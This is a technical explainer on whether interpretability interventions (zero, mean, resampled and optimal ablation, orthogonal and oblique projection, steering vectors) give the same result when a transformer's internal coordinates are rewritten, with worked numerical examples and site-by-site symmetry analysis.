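# Which ablations, projections and steering interventions depend on the choice of coordinates

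## Background: activations, coordinates and what it means for an intervention to stay the same

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers that the next stage uses. An activation, written h, is the list that the network computes at one internal location for one input. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work inside. They test what an activation represents by intervening on it, which means changing it while the network runs, letting the later stages continue from the changed value, and measuring the effect on the output.

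The numbers in an activation depend partly on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect what the network does. A researcher can rescale, mix or shift the numbers and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the rewritten network gives the same output for every input. Some rules for building an intervention change the network in the same way whichever version the researcher starts from. With other rules the change depends on the version, so an experimental result may come from the choice of coordinates as much as from anything the network has learned.

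### Three ways to change an activation

A site is the place in a model where a researcher reads and changes an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, the usual site is the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers also use sites inside the attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text.

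The simplest intervention is to replace all or part of the activation. If the new value carries no information about the input, this is an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four options for the new value: zero, the average activation over many inputs, noise, and a resampled activation, which is the one the network produces on another input. A researcher can also choose the other input deliberately, to swap one piece of information for another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this an interchange intervention, though much of the field calls it activation patching.

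To project out a direction, the researcher subtracts only the part of each activation that lies along it and keeps the rest. The researcher can measure that part using right angles, which gives an orthogonal projection, or using a separately chosen readout, which gives an oblique one. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, uses projections that are oblique in general.

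The remaining family of interventions shifts the model's behavior by adding a fixed steering vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, obtain v by running a model on 50 pairs of prompts that contrast in a trait such as formality, then averaging the differences in activation across pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "steering" more loosely to include clamping a latent (holding one unit of a learned dictionary of features at a set value), which is closer to replacement than to addition.

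### One network in two coordinate systems

An appendix to *LEACE* contains a data set small enough to follow by hand. Each activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a label z. x₁ and z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Since x₂ = x₁ + z, there are four possible activations.

Suppose that a network's first layer takes two numbers u and z and computes x₁ = u and x₂ = u + z, and that its second layer computes the output y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1. We can also describe the same hidden layer with the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁).

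| Label z | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Alternative coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 8 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 4 |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | −6 |

In the alternative coordinates, the first layer passes on u and z unchanged, and the second layer computes five times the first coordinate plus twice the second plus 1. The outputs in the last column are exactly the same as before.

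The general rule covers any change of the form h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a shift of the origin. Mathematicians call such a map affine, and linear when t is zero. In the example t is zero and A has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). If the next layer computes Wh + b, give it the new weights W′ = WA⁻¹ and the new bias b′ = b − WA⁻¹t. Then

W′h′ + b′ = WA⁻¹(Ah + t) + b − WA⁻¹t = Wh + b.

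Suppose the new coordinates also add 5 to the second number. The bias drops from 1 to −9, the activation (1, 2) becomes (1, 6), and the output is 5 + 12 − 9 = 8, the same as before. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the same derivation for a layer that applies a nonlinear function to Wh + b. The function receives the same input in both versions, so everything computed after it is unchanged too.

Such a rewriting, called a reparametrization, changes the internal coordinates but not the function. Only some choices of A and t are possible in a real transformer, depending on its architecture and on the site, but even a limited set of choices affects interventions. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, describes two checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that compute exactly the same function, although coordinate 17 in one is minus coordinate 203 in the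 other. Increasing coordinate 17 in the first is therefore the same intervention as decreasing coordinate 203 in the second by the same amount.

### The change and the recipe

Suppose a researcher has settled on one particular change, a function f that sends each activation h to a new value f(h). Write T for the change of coordinates, so that T(h) = Ah + t. In the new coordinates the same change is

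f′(h′) = T(f(T⁻¹(h′))).

To apply the same intervention in the new coordinates, we map h′ back to the old coordinates, make the change there, and map the result forward again. This is always possible because T has an inverse. Replacing h with a fixed value c becomes replacing h′ with Ac + t, and adding v becomes adding Av. Multiplying by a projection matrix P becomes h′ ↦ APA⁻¹(h′ − t) + t, which is more complicated but has the same effect on the network.

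*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proves this for causal models in general and for any one-to-one change of their variables. Its example is a small network that outputs 1 exactly when both of its binary inputs are 1. The two hidden units hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, so neither unit matches an input. Rotating the hidden layer back gives an equivalent model in which each hidden unit equals one input and the output unit only checks whether they add up to 2. Fixing one hidden unit in this model corresponds to adjusting both units together in the original.

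A change can be simple in one description and awkward in another. Geiger and colleagues give two equivalent logic circuits where setting one variable in the first corresponds to replacing the mechanisms of two variables in the second. Both changes have the same effect, so no individual change is specific to one coordinate system.

The recipe for an intervention, meaning the rule a researcher uses to get from data to a change, can depend on coordinates. For example, one recipe from the replacement family takes the median of each coordinate over a sample of activations and replaces every activation with the result. If the sample is (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 2), the medians are 1 and 2, so every activation becomes (1, 2) and the small network above outputs 8. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the same three activations are (0, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 0), and the medians are 1 and 0. That is the point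 (1, 1) in the original coordinates, and the network outputs 6. The same recipe, applied to the same network and data, therefore gives two different interventions.

### The test

The comparison just made is the test for any recipe:

1. Transform the activations into the new coordinates.
2. Apply the recipe to them there.
3. Transform the resulting change back.
4. Compare it with the change that the recipe gives directly in the old coordinates.

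Let D be the data and F(D) the change that the recipe F produces from it. The recipe passes the test for a coordinate change T if T⁻¹ ∘ F(T(D)) ∘ T = F(D), where ∘ means composition, with the rightmost map applied first. A recipe that passes the test for every T in a set of allowed coordinate changes is equivariant under that set.

The third step matters because even a good recipe usually gives different raw results in different coordinate systems. The vectors v and Av contain different numbers but make the same intervention. When Sweeney exactly relabelled a model's coordinates, the effect of steering changed by at most one part in ten thousand, although the lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after had no entries in common.

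Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make equivariance a condition on any claim about what a network represents. They also require that a statement about the resulting object, such as a direction, keep its truth value when the coordinates change. If both conditions hold, the finding is the same in all allowed coordinates. They reject a weaker standard under which only the final conclusion has to agree, because other researchers may reuse the object for something else.

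Statisticians have long held their estimators to the same standard. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) says that changing units or rotating the data should change the parameters in the matching way without changing the content of an inference. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) defines an estimator of a data set's center as affine equivariant if transforming the data by any invertible matrix and any shift transforms the estimate in the same way. The sample mean has this property. The spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is equivariant under shifts and rotations but not under general affine maps, as *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) explains.

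That paper also describes a fix. The analyst picks a few of the data points, uses the differences between them as the axes of a new coordinate system, computes the median there, and maps it back. Because these axes transform with the data, every analyst who picks the same points gets the same answer, whatever coordinates the data came in.

A recipe that fails the test depends on something besides the activations themselves, though that does not make it wrong. The coordinatewise median depends on the coordinate axes, and the spatial median depends on a notion of distance. There may be good reasons for either choice, but a researcher has to give them.

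### Displacements and probe weights

Two kinds of vector come up constantly in this work, and they respond to a change of coordinates in different ways. A displacement is a difference between two activations. Under h′ = Ah + t the shift cancels:

(Ah₂ + t) − (Ah₁ + t) = A(h₂ − h₁).

So a displacement v becomes v′ = Av. Steering vectors built from differences of activations are displacements.

A probe is a linear readout of an activation, wᵀh + b, which a researcher fits so that the result indicates some property of the input. Its coefficients w are the probe weights. For the readout to give the same value in the new coordinates, the weights must become w′ = A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, and the bias must become b′ = b − w′ᵀt. Substituting confirms it:

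w′ᵀh′ + b′ = wᵀA⁻¹(Ah + t) + b − wᵀA⁻¹t = wᵀh + b.

A change of units shows why displacements and weights transform in opposite ways. If we measure one coordinate in millimeters instead of centimeters, the number for every displacement along it is multiplied by ten, so the weight on it must be divided by ten to give the same readout.

In the four-point example, the label is x₂ − x₁, so the weights (−1, 1) with no bias compute it exactly. The rule converts them to (0, 1), which is correct because the label is the second number in the alternative coordinates. Multiplying the weights by A, as if they were a displacement, would give (−1, 2). For the activation that is (1, −1) in the alternative coordinates, those weights give −3 instead of the correct label, −1.

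Yao and colleagues point out that this mistake is easy to make because software stores both objects as arrays of the same length. The two laws agree only when A equals its inverse transpose, meaning that A is a rotation or a reflection.

### Four nested groups of maps

"Independent of coordinates" therefore means little unless we specify which changes of coordinates are allowed. Most of the discussion involves four groups of maps, each contained in the next. In the table, Q is a rotation or reflection matrix and s is a positive number.

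| Group | Form | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isometries | h′ = Qh + t | Distances, lengths of displacements, angles |
| Similarities | h′ = sQh + t | Angles and ratios of distances, but not absolute lengths |
| Affine maps | h′ = Ah + t, A invertible | Straight lines, parallels, averages, dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections |
| All invertible maps | Any one-to-one map, including curved ones | Only which activations are equal and which differ |

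The change of coordinates in the running example is affine but belongs to neither of the two smaller groups. In the original coordinates, the displacements from the activation (1, 2) to its neighbors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are (0, −2) and (−2, −2). They meet at 45 degrees, and the second is about 1.4 times as long as the first. In the alternative coordinates, the same displacements are (0, −2) and (−2, 0), which are equal in length and at right angles. The four activations form a slanted parallelogram in the original coordinates and a square in the alternative ones, so a recipe that relies on angles or lengths can give different results in the two systems.

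A recipe that passes the test for a large group also passes for every group inside it, but passing for a smaller group doesn't guarantee passing for a larger one. Passing for a larger group is therefore a stronger result, though fewer quantities remain meaningful under that group. For example, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that measures of similarity between two sets of activations based on canonical correlation analysis stay the same under any invertible linear map, whereas centered kernel alignment stays the same under rotations and reflections but not under linear maps in general.

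The largest group, which allows every one-to-one map, is too permissive for most purposes. A curved map does not preserve even an average. The mean of 0 and 2 is 1, but cubing both numbers, averaging the cubes and taking the cube root gives about 1.59. Geiger and colleagues also worry that under so large a group, the interventions that correspond to a simple change elsewhere may become too unnatural to explain anything. Yao and colleagues warn that with too small a group, researchers can mistake an accident of the coordinates for a property of the representation. They add that the choice of group is not entirely free, because a claim about the function the network computes must remain true under any reparametrization the architecture permits.

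## Deciding which coordinate changes count as equivalent

The smallest reasonable group of coordinate changes at a site contains those that the architecture allows there. To find them, we check whether adjusted weights can produce the new activation and other adjusted weights can take it as input. The allowed changes differ a good deal between sites, even within a single layer.

### The residual stream

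Many current language models normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it. They use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain:

RMSNorm(h) = Γh / rms(h),

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. A weight matrix W that reads the result computes WΓh / rms(h). Only the product WΓ matters, so we can store that product as the new weight matrix and set every gain to one. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, start from this step, which leaves the stream itself untouched.

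Now rotate the stream, h′ = Qh. A rotation preserves length, so rms(h′) = rms(h). The reading matrices become WΓQᵀ, every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied on the left by Q, and nothing else in the network changes. Li and Shen also allow one positive scale factor, h′ = sQh. The root mean square grows by the same factor s, so the division removes it. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes this last cancellation very slightly inexact.)

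No other affine map works in general. The activations h and 2h have the same normalized value, so a layer computes the same result from both. After a shift, h + t and 2h + t usually point in different directions, and no choice of later weights can make the two results equal again. A map that stretches some directions more than others changes the root mean square by a factor that depends on the activation, and fixed weights can't undo that either.

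Because each layer adds its update to the stream it has just read, all layers must share one rotation. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives this for LayerNorm, an older normalization that subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also leave the all-ones vector unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm applied to a centered activation, so the analysis above also applies to LayerNorm once the mean is subtracted from each update to the stream.

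The group of allowed coordinate changes is much smaller if the gains stay in the normalization layers. Suppose a stream has two coordinates with gains 2 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the matrix that applies the same gains has 1.5 in both diagonal entries and either 0.5 or -0.5 in both off-diagonal entries. The architecture stores only one gain per coordinate, so it cannot represent this matrix. Sweeney proves that if no two coordinates share the same gains in every normalization layer, the only rotations and reflections allowed are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In five public checkpoints, single layers had ties among as many as 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied in every layer. Applying allowed signed permutations to seven real models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013. GPT-2 doesn't allow independent sign flips because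 it uses LayerNorm, and applying them changed its output scores by 105.8.

The choice between these two groups affects which recipes pass. The coordinatewise median passes under signed permutations, since negating a list of numbers negates its median, but fails under rotations. Folding in the gains changes neither the activations in the stream nor the function the network computes, so a claim about that function should hold under all rotations. The smaller group, signed permutations, is the right one for work that must keep a separate number for each coordinate, such as a list of the most important coordinates.

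With the gains folded in, the architecture fixes the origin of the residual stream, and it fixes the dot product up to a single overall scale. Zero stays zero under h′ = sQh, so zero ablation passes the test. To remove a direction v by orthogonal projection, we multiply by P = I − vvᵀ/(vᵀv). The same recipe in the new coordinates uses v′ = sQv and gives

P′ = I − Qvvᵀ Qᵀ/(vᵀv) = QPQᵀ,

which is the original change written in the new coordinates. Orthogonal projection therefore passes too.

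### Queries and keys

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the normalized stream by three weight matrices. The dot product of a query q with a key k gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one, and the head passes on the weighted average of the values.

Queries and keys affect the output only through the scores. If we multiply the queries by any invertible matrix A and the keys by its inverse transpose, the scores stay the same:

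(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

So queries and keys are related in the same way as displacements and probe weights. The matrix A from the running example, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), sends the query (1, 2) to (1, 1), and its inverse transpose sends the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The scores are 1 and 2 in both versions, but the angle between the keys changes from 90 to 45 degrees, so what the head computes does not determine that angle. Orthogonal projection depends on such angles, so its result here also depends on the choice of coordinates.

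Yao and colleagues point to a practical case. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to the cosines of the angles between them. Two versions of the same model can therefore discard different tokens. In place of the cosine, they suggest a distance built from the scores,

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (qᵀ(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries that occur,

which is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. It comes out the same in every version of the model. It reduces to ordinary distance only if the queries happen to spread equally in all directions.

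Adding the same vector t to every key also leaves attention unchanged, because it adds qᵀt to every score for the query q, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that some bias terms in attention, including a bias on the keys, have no effect on the output. The result of zero-ablating a single key does depend on t, because the ablated key's score is 0 whatever t is, while the other scores all shift by qᵀt.

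### What rotary position encoding changes

In many models, the attention score also depends on how far apart two tokens are. Rotary position encoding adds this dependence by grouping the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair in its plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane has its own rate of rotation. If R(τ) is the combined rotation between two positions τ apart, the score is qᵀR(τ)k.

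Suppose we multiply the queries by A and the keys by B. To keep every score, we need

AᵀR(τ)B = R(τ) for every τ.

At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so AᵀB = I and B = A⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting this back gives R(τ)B = BR(τ), so B must commute with every rotation. If we treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number, R(τ) multiplies each of these numbers by a complex number of length one. Because the planes rotate at different rates, B cannot mix them. Within each plane, B can only multiply by a nonzero complex number, which is a rotation combined with a scaling. The matching query plane gets the same rotation and the inverse scaling.

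For a head with 128 coordinates, this cuts the number of free parameters in the change of coordinates from 16,384 to 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other changes are allowed on the query and key side if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same scoring rule. Yao and colleagues add that if several planes turn at the same rate, the group is larger and can mix those planes.

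The reduced group still doesn't fix a dot product, because each plane can be rescaled independently. For example, removing the direction (1, 0, 1, 0) from the two-plane key (1, 0, 0, 0) by orthogonal projection gives (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). If the scale of the second plane is doubled, the direction becomes (1, 0, 2, 0) and the same procedure gives (0.8, 0, −0.4, 0), which is (0.8, 0, −0.2, 0) in the original coordinates. Removing a direction that lies inside one plane gives the same result under every allowed change, because these changes preserve right angles within the plane. Zero ablation doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either. Rotary encoding makes the effect of a key shift depend on position, so softmax no longer removes it and the origin is fixed.

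### Values

The values allow the most. A head averages them with weights pⱼ and applies an output matrix W and a bias b. If v′ = Bv + t for any invertible B, the average changes in the same way as each value, because the weights sum to one:

Σpⱼv′ⱼ = BΣpⱼvⱼ + t.

W and b can therefore absorb the change by the general rule for the weights and bias of a next layer.

The running example can serve as the output side of a head, with output 3v₁ + 2v₂ + 1. Suppose two positions have values (1, 2) and (1, 0), with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The average is (1, 1.5) and the output is 7. In the coordinates (w₁, w₂) = (v₁, v₂ − v₁ + 5), the same output is written 5w₁ + 2w₂ − 9. The values become (1, 6) and (1, 4), their average is (1, 5.5), and the output is still 7. But ablating the head by setting its values to zero gives an output of 1 in the original coordinates and −9 in the new ones.

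The shift requires a bias on the values and one on the output. A model without these biases allows only the linear maps, so zero ablation of the values doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates in that model. Orthogonal projection depends on the coordinates with or without the biases. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the value (1, 2) leaves an output of 0.5, but the same procedure in the coordinates (v₁, v₂ − v₁) leaves an output of 3.

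Some models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Those heads must then share one change of coordinates for their values, a constraint built into *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that picks coordinates in which a model is easier to compress. Across all of GPT-2, van Nierop counts about 1.5 million redundant parameters out of 117 million, which come from the rotation of the stream and the invertible maps inside the heads.

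### Neurons

The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the neurons. We can always reorder them without changing the output, as long as we reorder the matching rows and columns of the two matrices.

Whether we can rescale a neuron depends on the nonlinear function. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing anything downstream. GELU, a smooth alternative, lacks this property, and Theus and colleagues list it as allowing only permutations. In gated layers, each neuron is the product of a gate and a second number computed without a nonlinearity. Li and Shen note that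 we can multiply the second number by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, if we divide the outgoing weights by the same factor. The sign of such a neuron therefore has no meaning by itself.

The architecture does not allow general rotations of the neurons. The second matrix could take rotated activations as input, but there are no weights between the nonlinear function and that matrix to perform the rotation.

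| Site | Allowed changes | Zero ablation | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One rotation or reflection and one scale for all layers | Passes | Passes |
| Queries, no rotary encoding | Any invertible linear map | Passes | Fails |
| Keys, no rotary encoding | The inverse transpose of the query map, plus shifts if there is a key bias | Fails for a single key if shifts are available | Fails |
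| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A rotation and a scale for each plane | Passes | Fails unless the direction lies in one plane |
| Values | Any invertible linear map, plus shifts if there are biases | Fails if shifts are available | Fails |
| ReLU or gated neurons | Reordering and rescaling | Passes | Fails unless the direction is a single neuron |
| GELU neurons without a gate | Reordering | Passes | Passes |

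### The architecture's symmetries as a minimum

Yao and colleagues draw from facts like these the rule that the group of coordinate changes counted as equivalent for a claim about a model must include every change the architecture allows at the site. Otherwise the claim is about one set of weights rather than the function the model computes.

They ask researchers to state the group, the kind of object, the procedure that extracts the object from activations, and the predicate, which is the property claimed of the object. Consider the claim that the directions for two concepts are perpendicular in an RMSNorm residual stream. The group consists of rotations, reflections and uniform scalings, and the object is a pair of lines through the origin. For each concept, the procedure might take the difference between the average activations with and without it. The predicate is that the lines meet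 at a right angle. This claim satisfies the rule, but the same claim about a head's keys does not, because the allowed maps there can turn a right angle into a 45-degree one.

A researcher could make almost any procedure pass by choosing a small enough group of coordinate changes, even one that allows no change. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it remains true. By this standard, a claim about the dimension of a subspace is stronger than a claim about the length of an activation.

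The architecture's symmetries are only a minimum because trained networks usually have more freedom than their architecture guarantees. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources of this freedom. For example, if a layer's activations stay within a smaller subspace on the training data, the weights that act on the unused directions can take any value. ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs give further freedom. These changes preserve the network's behavior on the data but not necessarily on every input, so they aren't part of the minimum that the rule requires.

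One objection to the rule is that training produces one particular set of weights. Their geometry is a fact about the model people use, so it shouldn't matter that other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept only that the geometry is a fact about the model. In their view, this fact concerns the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and a researcher who wants to generalize it has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

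That reply seems right, and it still allows for discoveries about training. As Morrow explains, plain gradient steps do not move along directions in which the function stays constant, but optimizers with momentum and similar refinements can. The coordinates in a finished model are therefore partly a product of the optimizer, and regularities in them may be worth studying. But such a regularity cannot explain the model's behavior on its own, because a rewritten model without it behaves identically.

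### Claims that cover separately trained models

A claim about how language models in general represent a concept has to hold across training runs, and separately trained models may differ by more than the architecture's symmetries. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a predictor as a representation followed by a head that turns it into an output, and studies the different pairs that give the same predictor. If the head can be any function, it can undo any one-to-one scrambling of the representation, so the predictions alone determine very little about the representation.

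Language models have a much simpler head. Each possible next token y has a learned vector g(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)), where f(x) is the last representation of the text x. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of this form give exactly the same probabilities, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

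The proof is short. Take two tokens, a and b. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the normalizing constant drops out of the ratio. Taking logarithms gives

(g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x).

If the representation has M coordinates, the difference vectors from M such pairs of tokens form the columns of two square matrices, L′ and L. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x) for every text x. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ does not depend on x.

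Roeder and colleagues use the term "diversity" for the condition that the matrices be invertible. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, which a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens normally provides. If the head has a bias for each token, the biases add constants to both sides of the equation, and the result becomes an affine map, f′(x) = Af(x) + t.

Without further assumptions, predictions determine the last representation only up to an invertible linear map. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the converse result that if we apply any invertible linear map to the last representation and refit the matrix that reads it, every token probability stays the same.

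Two trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, but in practice their representations are often related by a nearly linear map. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of models, fitted a linear map between their representations, and found that the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. However, similar outputs don't guarantee a nearly linear relation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are very close while their representations differ by a nonlinear map.

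The theorem also covers only the last representation, but most interventions happen in earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves an approximate result for inner layers, up to rigid transformations. The result requires the later computation to be locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that over small regions it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a bounded factor. Rewriting a layer with a strongly uneven linear map leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the later computation far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the guarantee weakens for exactly the rewritings in dispute.

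Experiments on real models give mixed results for the earlier layers. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96 to 100 percent of their coordinates in place. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, signed permutations of the whole stream failed on held-out data, and only a small share of coordinates had a stable partner. Rotations can work better than signed permutations. One way to test them is to rewrite a model using its allowed symmetries, average its weights with another model's, and check whether the average still works. Tran and colleagues found that this failed on large data sets when they retrained the whole model. Li and Shen instead learned a rewriting for both models at once, and the averaged models lost almost no performance for language models with 160 million parameters and only a little for some with billions.

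The affine group is a cautious choice for claims meant to hold across training runs. Theory supports it at the last layer, and at other layers no result justifies a smaller group unless extra conditions hold.

Another objection is that this group is so large that invariance under it is uninformative. Yao and colleagues restate a result by Kornblith and colleagues for representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs and whose activations are linearly independent. Under these conditions, no similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps can distinguish two such representations, because an invertible linear map can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any other such set of the same size. In the running example, the activations (1, 2) and (1, 0) could match any two independent vectors in another network. With all four activations, a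 match is no longer guaranteed, because the fourth is minus the first and a linear map preserves that relation.

The objection is correct about comparisons on small samples. A researcher can address it by using many more inputs than dimensions, or by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others. The objection applies less to interventions, because a recipe that passes the test for all affine maps still makes one definite change in the network, and that change can succeed or fail whatever the sample size. For example, replacing each activation with the average has a measurable effect.

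### Allowing every invertible map

The objection about emptiness does succeed against the largest group, which includes curved maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher chooses an invertible map from the network's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then swaps one variable's coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back to activations, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

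Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function, any algorithm that solves the task matches any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Since each input has its own activation, the map can label that activation with the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. A swap may produce a combination of labels that no input produces, but we can choose the map so that it sends this combination to an activation that leads to the required output.

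The assumption that different inputs produce different activations looks sound for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost surely holds for transformers before training. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports a hard test of trained transformers, using prompts that differed only in a separator symbol and had the same correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations on the translation prompts were 0.69 apart in the first layer and 4.2 apart in the last.

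Sutter and colleagues also found this effect in experiments. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one named person gives something to another, and predicts the recipient's name. The algorithm they tested has a variable that records the order of the names. With flexible nonlinear maps, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match to the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, became nearly perfect only late in training and rose roughly along with the model's accuracy on the task.

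The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find one that works on new inputs. In a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one candidate algorithm stayed near 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a nonlinear map with too little capacity. They know of no principled rule for how complex a map to allow. Allowing only affine maps assumes something about how networks store information. The random models give a practical reason for that assumption, because linear maps, unlike the flexible ones, distinguished them from a model that had learned the task.

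## Replacing a component's output: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

To ablate an attention head or a feed-forward layer, a researcher overwrites its whole output with some value c. The recipe only has to supply c, so the test for dependence on coordinates is short. The recipe passes for a coordinate change T if, applied in the new coordinates, it returns T(c). Most researchers choose c in one of four ways:

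- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the output that the component produces on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as the constant that minimizes the expected loss, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's.

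### The coordinate changes each value allows

Under h′ = Ah + t, the old origin moves to t. Zero ablation returns 0 in any coordinates, so it passes only if t = 0. Among affine maps, that leaves the linear ones. (A curved map that keeps the origin in place, such as cubing every coordinate, also passes.)

Mean ablation gives equivalent results under any invertible affine change of coordinates, because the mean of Ah + t is A times the mean of h, plus t. No larger group of coordinate changes has this property. To see why, suppose that T preserves averages for every set of activations and every choice of weights. Let S(h) = T(h) − T(0), which also preserves averages and satisfies S(0) = 0. Averaging a with the origin, with weight λ on a, gives S(λa) = λS(a). Averaging a and b equally and then doubling gives S(a + b) = S(a) + S(b). S is therefore linear, so T is affine.

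Resample ablation passes the test for every invertible map, including nonlinear ones, as long as the random draw does not depend on the coordinates. If the draw picks the input x*, the replacement value is h(x*) in the old coordinates and T(h(x*)) in the new ones, as the test requires. Picking the input whose activation is nearest to the current one violates this condition, because which activation is nearest can change with the coordinates.

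Optimal ablation is also unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates T, provided the best constant is unique. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is replaced with the constant a, and let a* be the minimizer of g. Given the value a′, the rewritten network computes what the original computes from T⁻¹(a′), so its expected loss is g(T⁻¹(a′)). This is smallest when T⁻¹(a′) = a*, so the best constant in the new coordinates is T(a*).

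If several constants tie for the lowest loss, T maps the full set of them to the corresponding set in the new coordinates, but which one the recipe picks can depend on the coordinates. The lowest loss is the same in every version of the network, so Li and Janson's measure of a component's importance, the rise in loss under ablation, does not depend on the coordinates, even with ties.

In practice nobody can write down the optimal constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure itself depends on the choice of coordinates. After the change h′ = Ah, a gradient step of size η, carried back to the old coordinates, moves the constant by −ηA⁻¹A⁻ᵀ∇g instead of −η∇g. The two steps agree only if A is a rotation or reflection. A search that reaches a unique minimum finds the same constant in both coordinate systems, but one that stops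 early may not.

### A shift and a cube

In the running example, the activations are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), and the output is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1. Adding 3 to the second coordinate changes the activations to (1, 5), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the next layer's bias drops from 1 to −5 to keep the output the same. The table shows the result of each recipe in the shifted coordinates, with the squared change in the output as the loss.

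| Recipe | Value in shifted coordinates | Same point in original coordinates | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, −3) | −5 | 65 |
| Mean | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 | 29 |
| Resampled | One of the four activations | The same activation | 8, 4, −2 or −6 | 58 |
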